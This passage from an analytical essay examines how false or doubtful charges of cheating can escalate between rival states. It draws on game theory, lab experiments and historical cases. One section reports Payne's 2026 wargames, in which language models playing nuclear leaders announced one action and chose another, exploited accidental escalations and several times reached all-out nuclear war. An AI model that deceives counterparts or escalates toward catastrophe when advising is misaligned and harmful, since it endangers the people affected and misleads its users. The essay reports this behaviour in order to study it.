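In the last row both governments are above 60%, although neither thinks the other's ambition alone makes a strike likely. Belmark crosses the threshold without any new act by Arvia, only because Arvia has become more afraid.

The mistake matters because, if Belmark really had been cheating, its leaders would have recognised the sabotage as the punishment Arvia had threatened, and they might have left their estimate of Arvia's ambition at 10%. The totals after the sabotage would then have been 40% for Arvia and 30% for Belmark.

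The result also depends on the assumption that each point of fear adds half a point, which nobody has measured. If each point added only 0.3, both totals would stay below 50% even after the blackout. The threshold can change too. If Belmark and Arvia built enough spare capacity to cut the cost of suffering a first strike from 100 to 70, each would need to be about 86% sure of an attack before striking, and the same quarrel would not lead to war. If a first strike became so effective that it cost the attacker only 30, even the totals after a justified punishment would be high enough, or nearly high enough, to justify striking.

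### Punishing only the guilty

A first strike is a response to what a rival may do next, whereas Arvia's original decision was about how to respond to doubtful evidence of what Belmark had already done. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this decision with several potential attackers and one defender. In each play, at most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for all its evidence, such as the systems targeted, the location of the servers and the style of the code. The signal may show nothing unusual after a real attack, suggest an attack when there was none, or fit more than one culprit. The defender wants to retaliate against the guilty party and nobody else.

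Retaliation gives the defender a benefit *y*, such as a stronger reputation or revenge. If the target is innocent, the defender also loses 1. When the defender believes that a suspect is guilty with probability *β*, retaliation is worth *y* − (1 − *β*) on average, so the defender retaliates when *y* is greater than the probability that the suspect is innocent. A defender with a *y* of one quarter has to be more than 75% sure of the suspect's guilt. Baliga and colleagues assume that *y* is always below 1, so no defender gains by punishing a party it knows is innocent.

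The probability of guilt depends on the technical evidence and on how often each suspect tends to attack. One of the paper's examples, with its real countries renamed Arvia, Belmark and Corland, shows how the two combine. Belmark has an opportunity to attack Arvia a third of the time, Corland has one a third of the time, and otherwise nobody does. Arvia needs to be 75% sure of a suspect's guilt before it retaliates. It misses a third of all attacks. The Belmark attacks it detects all leave trace 1, while the Corland attacks it detects are split evenly between trace 1 and trace 2, which only Corland can produce.

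In equilibrium, Belmark uses 80% of its opportunities and Corland uses 50%. Trace 1 therefore comes from Belmark with probability 16/21 (about 76%), which is just high enough for Arvia to retaliate. In the other 24% of cases, Arvia punishes Belmark for something Corland did, even though it knows the exact odds and reasons correctly.

### Better evidence can weaken deterrence

Suppose next that Arvia improves its sensors and detects every attack by Belmark, but the third it used to miss leave trace 2. That trace used to identify Corland, but now has a 62% chance of coming from Belmark and a 38% chance of coming from Corland, so Arvia can't punish either of them for it. Corland has nothing to fear and attacks at every opportunity. It therefore accounts for more of the attacks that leave trace 1, which lowers Belmark's share of those to 62% as well, so Arvia stops retaliating altogether. Both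 rivals then attack whenever they can, and the chance of an attack in any one play of the game rises from 43% to 67%.

Baliga and colleagues prove that some improvements in the defender's information always strengthen deterrence. Reducing false alarms strengthens it because each remaining alarm is more convincing and a real attack changes the defender's evidence more. Better detection also strengthens it if the defender can correctly identify the culprits it newly detects, or if detection and identification are independent. Missing an attack entirely is better for deterrence than detecting it without enough confidence to punish anyone, because the unclear cases only cast doubt on the evidence against others.

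Being able to find conclusive evidence of some attacks can also lead to more attacks. In another of their examples, a defender faces a single attacker. A warning goes off after three-quarters of attacks, but also a quarter of the time when there has been no attack. The attacker attacks 25% of the time, and the defender retaliates after two-thirds of the warnings. Then the defender learns to recognise a piece of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it after a quarter of attacks. Warnings without the code now look more like false alarms, so the defender retaliates after only a third of them. In response, the attacker attacks 33% of the time.

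The paper evaluates this change by the number of attacks and finds it harmful. In the same results, the defender retaliated against an innocent party in 12.5% of plays before the discovery and 5.6% afterwards. In a restraint regime, where one wrong punishment can start a spiral, a government might accept a few more violations to halve such errors.

Baliga and colleagues' advice to commit in advance rests on a similar trade-off. In their example, a defender can receive a weak or a strong warning. If it decides case by case, it retaliates half the time after either. The best policy it could announce beforehand is to retaliate three-quarters of the time after a strong warning and never after a weak one. This firmer threat deters more attacks, so weak warnings are more often false. Under this policy, the defender would also hit an innocent party in one in eight cases where no attack had occurred,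 instead of one in four.

*Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that can advertise its ability to retaliate but can't be sure who attacked. In some equilibria the advertising deters the attacker, but in one the defender gains by luring the attacker into attacking more.

When Baliga and colleagues let one attacker in their model disguise itself, it preferred to pose as a rival that was already aggressive or whose own attacks were easy to detect and identify. By the same reasoning, Corland would frame Belmark because Arvia already suspected Belmark and because evidence that pointed to Belmark was usually right.

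### The missing reply

The game in this model ends after two stages, attack and retaliation. A party that suffers retaliation loses 1 point, whether or not it was guilty, and cannot strike back. The model can be used to calculate how often a rational defender punishes the wrong party, but it leaves out counter-retaliation, which is where an escalation spiral would begin.

In their conclusion, Baliga and colleagues discuss what they consider a more realistic case, which their model omits, where a country might both attack others and be attacked itself. If B attacked A and A mistakenly retaliated against C, C might correctly identify A as its attacker and strike back, and the fighting could spread. But if C couldn't tell who had hit it, it might do nothing, and misattribution would then act as a "firewall" against wider escalation. They leave this version for future research.

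The firewall would be of little use to Arvia, which had publicly threatened to sabotage cheaters. A punishment deters future cheating only if the punished party knows who carried it out and why, so a government that wants to be recognized as the enforcer also has to take the blame when it punishes the wrong party.

Leaving out counter-retaliation also affects some of the results. Baliga and colleagues find that adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's arsenal always strengthens deterrence, while adding a milder one can weaken it, because an unsure defender is tempted to use the milder weapon when it would otherwise have used a more destructive one. If the model included counter-retaliation, a more destructive weapon might also provoke a heavier reply from an innocent party.

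A rough correction is to raise the cost of hitting an innocent party, as a stand-in for the risk of a spiral. If that cost doubles in the example with Corland, Arvia has to be 87.5% sure before it retaliates, so trace 1 is no longer sufficient. Arvia then never punishes Belmark by mistake, which makes a spiral less likely, but its caution also benefits its rivals. Belmark now uses every opportunity to attack, and the chance of an attack rises from 43% to 50%.

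### Retaliation by vote

Arvia might instead belong to an alliance that decides by vote whether to retaliate. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, examined how the voting rule affects such an alliance's mistakes by treating the vote as a binary classifier, like a medical test that separates the sick from the healthy. A true positive is retaliation for a real attack. A false positive is retaliation against a party that did nothing, either because there was no attack or because somebody else was responsible. A lower voting threshold increases both kinds of retaliation.

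In Aambø's main example, the four members of an alliance each vote on their own evidence. If each votes to retaliate with probability *a* after a real attack and *b* otherwise, the binomial formula gives the chance that enough of them vote yes. The table below applies that formula to two of Aambø's cases, good evidence (*a* = 85%, *b* = 5%) and poor evidence (*a* = 60%, *b* = 20%).

| Votes needed | Good evidence: real attack punished | Good evidence: innocent party punished | Poor evidence: real attack punished | Poor evidence: innocent party punished |
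|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 99.9% | 18.5% | 97% | 59% |
| 2 of 4 | 98.8% | 1.4% | 82% | 18% |
| 3 of 4 | 89% | 0.05% | 48% | 3% |
| 4 of 4 | 52% | under 0.001% | 13% | 0.2% |

With good evidence, requiring two votes out of four works better than letting one member decide alone. A lone member would punish 85% of real attacks and 5% of innocent parties. Aambø compared seven ways of weighting the votes in 14 such cases, measuring the probability that a real attack produces a higher vote total than a false alarm. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Equal votes averaged 0.93, and control by a single country averaged 0.72, the lowest of the seven. In one case, the country in control was the worst informed of the four and scored below 0.5.

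With equal weights, a threshold of two votes out of four did best overall. Aambø calls this majority rule, although it requires only half the votes. Excluding one case with almost worthless evidence, this rule led to punishment for about 92% of real attacks and 12% of innocent parties on average. In Aambø's model, an attacker facing those odds would attack only if its gain was more than about 11.5 times its loss from retaliation.

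If real attacks are rare, a false positive rate of 12% can make most punishments wrong. If the alliance votes on 100 suspicions, of which five are real, it will punish between four and five real attackers and about eleven innocent parties, so seven in ten punishments will be wrong. Aambø chose the threshold by subtracting the false positive rate from the true positive rate, which weights both kinds of error equally and ignores how common attacks are. An alliance that worried about spirals would set the threshold higher. With good evidence, raising it from two votes to three would cut the share of wrong punishments in this example from 21% to 1%, but another tenth of real attackers would go unpunished.

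Aambø also assumes that members judge independently, but admits that this is highly unlikely in practice, since allies share intelligence and influence one another. This assumption is probably the model's weakest point. If all four members relied on the same mistaken report from Arvia's intelligence service, they would all vote the same way, and the alliance would be wrong as often as Arvia alone. Aambø describes the results as illustrative patterns, not general findings. Like Baliga and colleagues' game, the model ends with the retaliation.

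### Attacking a project that may not exist

Arvia mainly feared what Belmark could do with a finished project. In this situation a government attacks to prevent a shift in power, and if it waits for certainty it may act too late. Political scientists had long held that large, rapid shifts caused by economic growth were enough to cause preventive wars. Debs and Monteiro (2014) pointed out in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments, which governments choose to make. If everyone could see the investment, the threat of preventive war would deter it and there would be peace. But a government that can hide the investment may be tempted to present its rivals with a fait accompli. The rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that the investment exists.

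An example simpler than their model shows how this can lead to attacks on innocent states. Belmark gains 50 points if it completes a secret AGI project and loses 50 if Arvia attacks it, whether or not there was a project. Arvia loses 100 points if a project succeeds and 30 if it attacks. An attack always stops the project, so Arvia attacks when it puts the chance of a project above 30%. Its intelligence service reports suspicious signs in 80% of cases where there is a project and in 20% where there is none.

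In equilibrium, both sides randomize. If Belmark never started a project, Arvia would ignore the reports, and Belmark would gain by starting one. If Belmark always started one, Arvia would always attack, and Belmark would do better to abstain. Belmark therefore starts a project a little under 10% of the time, just often enough that a suspicious report means a 30% chance of a project. Arvia attacks after 71% of such reports, and in seven out of ten of those attacks Belmark has no project.

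That proportion depends on how much Arvia loses by attacking. Belmark cheats just often enough to make an attack barely worthwhile, so the less Arvia loses by attacking, the weaker the evidence on which it attacks. If Arvia lost 10 points instead of 30 by stopping a project, perhaps by sabotaging a cooling system rather than sending bombers, it would attack at a 10% chance of a project. Belmark would start projects less than 3% of the time, but Arvia would still attack after 71% of the suspicious reports, and nine in ten of its attacks would hit an innocent Belmark. Sabotage would deter more projects without preventing mistaken attacks. If intelligence were perfect, Arvia would attack only real projects, so Belmark would never start one and there would be no attacks, as in Debs and Monteiro's case of visible investment.

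*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that invests in nuclear weapons over time and another that sees its progress only imperfectly. *Attacking the Unknown Weapons of a Potential Bomb Builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models a state suspected of building a bomb, which can open its facilities to inspection, and an enemy that otherwise depends on imperfect spying.

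An innocent Belmark may refuse an inspection that could clear it, because inspectors learn where a country's installations are and how good they are, and an enemy could use that information in a war. In the example, an innocent Belmark has about a 14% chance of being attacked and so an expected loss of about 7 points. If it would lose more than that from a visit, it will refuse and take the risk. Arvia could change this calculation by announcing that it will treat any refusal as proof of guilt. Belmark would then admit inspectors unless a visit would do it more harm than the attack itself. But a government that thinks its survival depends on hiding its weaknesses might still refuse, and Arvia would then attack an innocent country with more confidence than before.

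Belmark may also be unable to prove its innocence. Inspecting one site reveals little about unlisted sites. Even if Belmark has no project today, it could start one after the inspectors leave, which is what Arvia fears.

Debs and Monteiro applied their theory to the Iraq War of 2003, but the political scientist William Spaniel objected that imperfect information could not explain the war, because Saddam Hussein had taken credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the fighting. The theory fits best where the accused has no time or no credible means to offer evidence. A government that attacks despite a credible offer probably has reasons other than doubt.

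### How a spiral can end

In the models discussed so far, conflict either grows or stops because the game ends. In *Cycles of Conflict*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014) try to explain why most conflict spirals eventually end. Their examples include Northern Ireland, where a 1994 ceasefire led to the Good Friday agreement, and Colombia, where a 1957 power-sharing agreement followed a century of recurring civil wars.

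In one model, two groups take turns acting, and a new leader acts for the group on each turn. The leader doesn't know the history and sees only how the other group's last act looked. Peaceful acts sometimes look hostile, but hostile acts never look peaceful. Unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, a normal leader wants to answer peace with peace and hostility with hostility. There is also a small chance that the other group is a bad type, which is always hostile.

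Suppose the chance of a bad type is 10% and 5% of peaceful acts look hostile. Mutual peace is worth 3 points and mutual hostility 1, and a leader who is peaceful towards a hostile opponent loses 3. With these payoffs, leaders act peacefully only if they put the chance of a bad type below about 30%. The groups begin at peace. If the first leader to respond sees an apparently hostile act, there has been only one chance for a misreading, so a bad type is the likelier explanation. By Bayes' rule, the leader's estimate rises from 10% to 69%, and the leader replies with hostility. The next leader sees real hostility and can't tell whether it is a reply to a misread act.

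As time passes, however, there are more past occasions when a misreading could have started the feud, so hostility becomes weaker evidence of the other group's type.

| Turns since the last fresh start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of a bad type after apparent hostility | 69% | 53% | 44% | 37% | 33% | just under 30% |

On the sixth turn, the estimate falls below the threshold, and the leader makes a peaceful move whatever the other group has just done. If that group is normal, it responds in kind unless it misreads the move, and the cycle starts again. If it is a bad type, the peaceful move fails, and the leaders try again six turns later.

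This is more hopeful than the results for tit-for-tat, where a false alarm can keep retaliation going indefinitely, but making mistakes rarer does not help much. When misreadings are rare, apparent hostility is stronger evidence of a bad type, and leaders wait longer before trying peace again. If only 1% of peaceful acts looked hostile, a feud could last up to 26 turns instead of six. Two normal groups would see hostility on about 12% of turns, compared with 16% when misreadings were five times as common, and that share would stay close to 12% however rare misreadings became. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that, in general, conflict between normal groups disappears only if both misreadings and the suspicion of a bad type become very rare. A better satellite would not be enough to eliminate conflict between Arvia and Belmark while Arvia's leaders still thought Belmark might be a habitual cheat.

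The model also depends on groups forgetting how the feud began. If a group learned that its own misread act had started the feud, it would realise that the other side's hostility had been a reply and would go back to cooperating at once. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think it realistic that groups don't know this, since disagreement about who started a conflict is common. The result still holds if leaders see any fixed number of past acts, remember a limited number of old grievances, or do not know how long the feud has lasted, though in those versions peace no longer returns on a regular schedule. They also cite an alternative model by Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti, in which information about each group accumulates and the outcome is either permanent war or permanent peace.

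Arvia and Belmark each remember exactly how the quarrel began, but their accounts differ. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, leaders who are more confident that the other side started the conflict tend to fight, while those who are unsure make peace. A misattributed violation leaves both sides confident, because Belmark knows it kept to the limit and Arvia believes it has proof that Belmark did not. The two can therefore make peace only if Arvia starts to doubt its evidence. New analysts reviewing the old file might do that, but the officials who signed the original report would find it harder.

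The model also assumes that both sides survive each round of fighting. In its basic version the fighting does not grow more severe, although an extension adds escalating acts within each feud. In the reciprocal-fear example, both governments passed the threshold for an all-out strike after one punishment and one reply, far too early for hostile acts to have stopped being evidence of the other side's intentions. The gradual recovery that Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe is plausible for a feud over burnt-out cooling systems, but much less so between rivals who can disable each other overnight.

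## Laboratory games, surveys and wargames

Game-theoretic models assume that players follow their rules exactly and calculate the odds correctly. To see how people actually behave, experimenters have paid volunteers to play similar games in which a computer adds errors. Most volunteers are students playing for a few dollars, so the results are better evidence of how people treat doubtful signals than of how a cabinet would respond to sabotage.

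### Waiting before punishing

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people at Harvard play the repeated prisoner's dilemma on computers. A player who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the version of the game. After every round there was a 7/8 chance of another, so a match lasted about eight rounds, and then everyone changed partners. In most versions, the computer reversed one intended move in eight at random. It told the player who had made the move, but the partner saw only the result. All the players knew the error rate.

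A player who saw a breach couldn't tell whether the partner had meant it. A player who meant to hold back in all eight rounds had a 66% chance of breaching at least once by accident. With accidents this frequent, two tit-for-tat players would hold back only about 55% of the time by the eighth round. Punishing only after two breaches in a row makes a mistaken punishment much less likely, because the chance of two consecutive accidents in eight rounds is only about 10%.

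In the versions where mutual restraint could be an equilibrium, players let a partner's first breach pass 63% to 77% of the time, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Many wrote afterwards that they had given the partner the benefit of the doubt and would have retaliated only after two or three breaches. Kindness does not seem to explain this, because players who gave away more money in a separate game were no more lenient than the others. That is encouraging for rival governments, which have little goodwill toward each other.

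The error rate also affected how people played. The table shows the version in which holding back gave the partner 8 points.

| Error rate | Moves that held back | First breaches overlooked | Returns to restraint just after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Players showed restraint about as often with one error in sixteen moves as with none, but much less often with one in eight. Fudenberg and colleagues had no explanation for why players were, if anything, slightly more lenient at the lower error rate.

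Leniency also earned more points. With one error in eight moves and the same 8-point benefit, a player using tit for two tats could expect about 29.7 points per match against the mix of strategies that people actually used, compared with 24.0 for a player who never forgave a breach and 21.0 for one who breached in every round. Breaching in the first round and then playing tit for two tats could have scored slightly higher than any of these, but almost nobody tried it.

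However, many of the lenient players were not forgiving. In two versions of the game, about a quarter of the players seemed to wait for three successive rounds in which either side breached, and then breach for the rest of the match. Such a player tolerates one or two false alarms but not a longer run, even if some of the breaches were the player's own accidents.

There was also no sign that anyone played Pavlov, although it was an equilibrium in the version with the highest benefit and evolutionary models had favoured it. Fudenberg and colleagues had suspected that people would find it counterintuitive to hold back right after both sides had breached. Prudent Pavlov and Herrera and Kydd's rule both end feuds this way, so two governments would probably have to agree on such a rule beforehand, since neither could expect the other to adopt it instinctively.

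When holding back gave the partner only 3 points and took 2 from the player, players held back in just 32% of moves, and constant breaching was the most common and most profitable strategy. People were patient only when mutual restraint was worth enough to them. If Arvia and Belmark each valued winning the race to AGI far more than the agreement, the Harvard results would give little reason to expect patience from either.

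The replication atlas kept by FORRT, a project that promotes reproducible research, lists one attempt to repeat the study. Camerer and colleagues made that attempt in 2016 and found a significant effect in the same direction.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about false accusations. Players knew how often errors happened, and those who played without errors were much less lenient. Arvia's ministers don't know how often their intelligence service is wrong. If they think it is almost never wrong, they have no more reason to wait than the players in the error-free game. The accidents were also real breaches that the player responsible knew about, whereas Belmark had done nothing.

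### Punishing on poor evidence

Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010), in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, expected people to punish less as their evidence got worse, but people punished more. The researchers put 192 people, mostly undergraduates in Bonn, into groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, every member received 20 units and decided how many to pay into a common pool. Each unit in the pool returned 0.4 units to every member, so the group earned the most if everyone paid in everything, but each member earned the most by paying nothing.

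Members then received a report of what each of the others had paid in. In three versions, 100%, 90% or 50% of the reports were accurate, and the rest showed a random number. Each member got separate reports, so two members could see different figures for the same person, as in private monitoring. In these versions, every member also had 10 units to spend on punishment, and each unit spent took 3 from the target. In a fourth version, half the reports were false and nobody could punish.

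| Version | Average payment into the pool (out of 20) | Share of opportunities to punish that members used | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reports | 16.8 | 12.8% | 36.7 |
| 90% accurate | 16.4 | 17.5% | about 35.5 |
| 50% accurate | 11.3 | 25.2% | 31.2 |
| 50% accurate, no punishment | 8.8 | – | about 35.3 |

The two approximate figures follow from the game's payoffs. Each member would have earned 30 in a group that never contributed or punished, and 42 in a group that cooperated perfectly.

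Members punished about twice as often when half the reports were false as when all were accurate, but each punishment was slightly milder and depended less on what the report showed. The version with 90% accurate reports did not differ significantly from the other two.

When reports were 90% accurate, members paid in nearly as much as they did with perfect information, but the punishments cost so much that the group ended up about where it would have been without any. A member who pays in all 20 units can only be misreported as paying less. If all four members do so, they generate twelve reports a round, and there is a 72% chance that at least one of them falsely makes a member look like a cheat.

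Grechenig and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should restrict sanctions when evidence is poor, for example through a high standard of proof, even if that means having no sanctions at all. Their case is strong for the version of the game in which half the reports were false, because punishment did not significantly raise payments and left everyone poorer. When 90% of reports were accurate, the case depends on what the group is trying to protect. Governments that feared a catastrophe might accept mistaken punishments if punishment kept compliance high, as long as those wrongly punished did not retaliate.

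People were much more patient at Harvard than in Bonn, where they readily punished one another. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one plausible reason is that punishing had fewer consequences for the punisher in Bonn. In the prisoner's dilemma at Harvard, a player could punish only by abandoning restraint toward the partner, who would see it and could respond in the next round. In Bonn, a member could pay 1 unit to take 3 from another person and remain anonymous. Covert sabotage is closer to the Bonn game. If this explanation is right, governments will act on weak evidence more often as enforcement carries fewer consequences for them and becomes easier to deny.

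People with no stake in the quarrel may be more careful. In an experiment in Baumann and Friehe's *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, a third party decided whether to punish someone suspected of taking another player's money. The quality of the evidence affected how often third parties punished, but the size of the harm and the size of the sanction did not. Courts are supposed to behave this way, but it conflicts with economic models, in which stronger proof is needed when a mistaken punishment would do more damage. Someone who applied the same standard to violations would need no more evidence to attack a data centre than to send a protest note. Potential thieves responded strongly to the chance of punishment but not to its severity.

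A restraint regime could also hand punishment to a central body. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, 2016), players could move between groups with different arrangements for punishing. The popularity of central punishment depended on the combination of how well players could observe each other's contributions and whether cooperative members escaped punishment. This suggests that a body that often punished the innocent would lose support, but the players were individuals who could switch groups more easily than states can.

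Surveys suggest that the public also cares about attribution. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, an experiment on cyber and conventional attacks, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) found that people supported retaliation less when it was less certain who was responsible. That would restrain a government that admitted its doubts. But respondents take the stated level of certainty as given, and Arvia's voters would hear about the evidence from officials already persuaded by it. Public opinion is therefore a weaker check on officials who are sincerely mistaken than on officials who know they are guessing.

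### When the punished party can respond

The Bonn experiment also recorded how people responded to being wrongly punished. Members who had contributed less than the group average and were punished contributed more in the next round, by about 0.7 units for each punishment point. Members who had contributed the average or more then contributed about 0.5 units less per point. A typical punishment of around two points thus led a cooperative member to contribute about one unit less, out of 20.

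The size of this reaction did not depend significantly on how accurate the reports were, and there was no clear sign that cooperative members reacted less to punishment when they knew that half the reports were false. Members who paid in at least the average cut their payments by a further 1.4 units a round when half the reports were false, whatever punishment they received.

Wrongful punishment therefore eroded cooperation but did not start a feud. The design made a feud almost impossible, because members learned how many points they had received but not from whom, and the computer relabelled the players every round. Unlike Belmark, which knew whom to blame, an innocent member could only contribute less or punish others at random.

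Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let people respond to punishment with punishment of their own. Cooperative members became less willing to punish those who contributed little. Cooperation broke down, and the groups earned less than groups in which nobody could punish. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, the working paper on the same design, reports that cooperation declined whether people stayed with the same partners or met strangers, and that participants wasted much of their money on confrontations.

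In the Nikiforakis experiment, people punished less for fear of counter-retaliation, and still lost money in feuds. A government with the same fear will also be slower to punish, whether the target is innocent or guilty. If the fear is strong enough, a restraint regime could collapse without any feud, because nobody would be willing to enforce it.

Ten rounds or so may be too few for people to learn to avoid such losses. Engelmann and Nikiforakis extended this line of work to 30 rounds and a wider range of punishment strategies. They note that in some evolutionary models, punishment by group members is less likely to raise earnings when people have this wider range, even in the long run.

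Even people who want to respond in kind may escalate. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays, Frith and colleagues (2003) asked pairs of people to take turns pressing on each other's finger with the same force they had just felt. The force grew by roughly 40% with every turn, doubling about every two turns. A force feels weaker to people when they produce it than when someone else applies it to them, so each person pressed harder than intended and then felt the other's reply as an escalation.

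This effect comes from the way the brain handles touch, which plays no part in how governments judge sabotage. The experiment still matters here because it removes most of the usual causes of a spiral, such as anger, the prospect of gain and disputes about who started it. If governments underrate the harm that they inflict, as research on bias in judging others suggests, even strictly proportionate retaliation could escalate, and a government that wanted to match an attack would have to do less harm than felt equal.

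### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Students in a nuclear wargame don't face anything like the real stakes, and former officials are hard to recruit in large numbers, so some researchers have begun to use language models as players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash act as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

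On every turn, each model assessed the situation in writing and predicted the rival's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions formed a ladder of 30 steps, from complete surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

Payne also built in accidents. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more aggressive. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, so the escalation looked deliberate to the rival. Accidents happened in 86% of the games.

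In game theory, a contrite player accepts punishment for an accident, but in the passages that Payne quotes, the models reasoned about how to exploit one. After an accident in a game between two copies of Gemini, one copy reasoned that its rival now thought it more reckless than it was, and that it could use this impression to secure its gains. GPT-5.2 and Claude reasoned similarly. Each model issued a public statement every turn and could have used it to explain that the escalation was unintended, though a rival would have had little reason to believe it.

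The opposite mistake, treating a deliberate act as unintended, also occurred. Claude often did more than it had announced once the fighting approached the nuclear level. GPT-5.2's assessment was that Claude either misjudged how others would see its choices or could not control its own escalation. Payne argues that the escalation was a deliberate strategy. A government used to accidents may likewise excuse an act that its rival intended.

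All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, first a final nuclear warning and then an expanded nuclear campaign, and the accident rule turned it into all-out war.

The models sometimes identified the spiral in their written reasoning, but this did not always lead them to de-escalate. In one game between two copies of Claude, one copy described an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral in which going further risked catastrophe. It then chose a large campaign of nuclear strikes, reasoning that backing down would teach rivals everywhere that pressure worked. In a game against Gemini, Claude suggested that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for plans to strike first, and it chose to de-escalate.

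No model in the tournament chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear-level action, the rival de-escalated only 25% of the time. Escalation depended heavily on which models were playing. In one scenario about the credibility of an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear attack in a 16-turn game.

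GPT-5.2 also escalated further in games with a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its highest action in a typical game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. It won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne could not completely isolate the effect of time pressure. If the effect is real, it is relevant to a suspected AGI project, because a government that believes its rival is months from success also believes it has a deadline.

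The rules of the game probably account for part of the aggression. Territory moved towards the side that took the more aggressive action, and a large enough lead ended the game, so a model lost territory if it held back and its opponent did not. In some scenarios, a rising power was also told that its opportunity might not come again. Payne cautions that the results are not statistically robust because there were only 21 games. Newer versions have since replaced the models. None of the games included an agreement to hold back or an accusation of breaking one. The accidents were real escalations that looked intentional, so the simulation did not test responses to false alarms.

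The results are direct evidence about language models, and they matter most if governments use them as advisers. According to Payne, defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring this. An official in Arvia who asked a model how to respond to Belmark's blackout might get different advice depending on the model and whether the question mentioned a deadline. Calm answers in a test without a deadline would be weak evidence of how a model would advise in a crisis with one.

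Simulations with language models are much weaker evidence about governments. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and they have no allies to consult or voters to answer to. He argues that simulations can help explain human crises only if researchers first check them against human behaviour. Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made such a check by comparing language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the researchers framed the scenario, and failed to allow for differences between opponents.

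A government might nevertheless want to automate its threats. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that people may find a nuclear threat more credible if an automated system would carry it out, because humans would have less control over it. Having less human control would also make a false alarm more dangerous. Arvia's threat would deter more cheats if it could not be called off, but nobody could then prevent the sabotage of a weather centre after a false alarm.

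### The reaction of an innocent party

Tit-for-tat models predict that one false alarm can start an endless feud, but most of the Harvard players let a first apparent breach pass. They had to judge a doubtful act, and knowing that one move in eight was an accident gave them a reason to forgive. Belmark would instead have to judge Arvia's motives, and it would have the same reason to forgive only if it believed that Arvia had made an honest mistake.

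None of these experiments tested that situation. In Bonn, people punished on false evidence, but the victims could not identify their punishers. In the Nikiforakis experiments, victims could retaliate, but the punishers had acted on accurate information. In the Harvard games and Payne's simulation, the side that caused an accident knew what it had done.

An experimenter could combine the designs by running the Bonn game with 90% accurate reports, revealing who punished whom, and letting victims retaliate. Half of the innocent victims would also see the false report that led to their punishment. If they retaliated much less than the other innocent victims, this would support the idea that an accuser can stop a spiral by showing its evidence. If they retaliated just as often, an honest explanation would be of little use, and the best chance to prevent a spiral would come before the first punishment.

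## Historical cases of false or doubtful charges of rule-breaking

Governments have several times accused a rival of breaking a rule about weapons on evidence that later proved wrong or remains inconclusive. Their responses ranged from a diplomatic query to an invasion. Historians and reporters have described seven such cases between 1981 and 2026 in enough detail to compare them, though the latest rests on one news report with anonymous sources. How far each dispute escalated depended a good deal on whether the accuser checked the charge before acting and how hard it was to check.

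### Two Chinese ships

In July 1993, the United States told China that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship bound for the Gulf, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran, chemicals that can be used to make mustard gas and nerve agents. China had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention that January, but it did not take effect until 1997. American officials relied on secret intelligence. US warships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe*, and American pressure on Gulf governments kept it out of its scheduled ports, so it waited at sea for about three weeks.

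China denied the charge, protested, and then agreed to open the ship. Saudi officials led the search in the port of Dammam, with American experts advising them. By 4 September they had searched the containers and found neither chemical. China demanded an apology and compensation, but Washington refused both, saying it had acted in good faith on information from several sources. China did not retaliate, and it ratified the convention in 1997. Chinese commentators still recall the episode as a humiliation.

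The charge was easy to settle once both sides had agreed on a search, because inspectors can open every container on a ship. Saudi Arabia led the search, which also let China accept it without submitting to an American one. The accuser had already harmed the accused by then, but it had not used force.

Almost 33 years later, US forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the same region. According to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), an intelligence report circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Supplying such parts to a country without nuclear weapons would break China's promise under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to help such countries get the bomb.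 However, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not specify where the ship was going.

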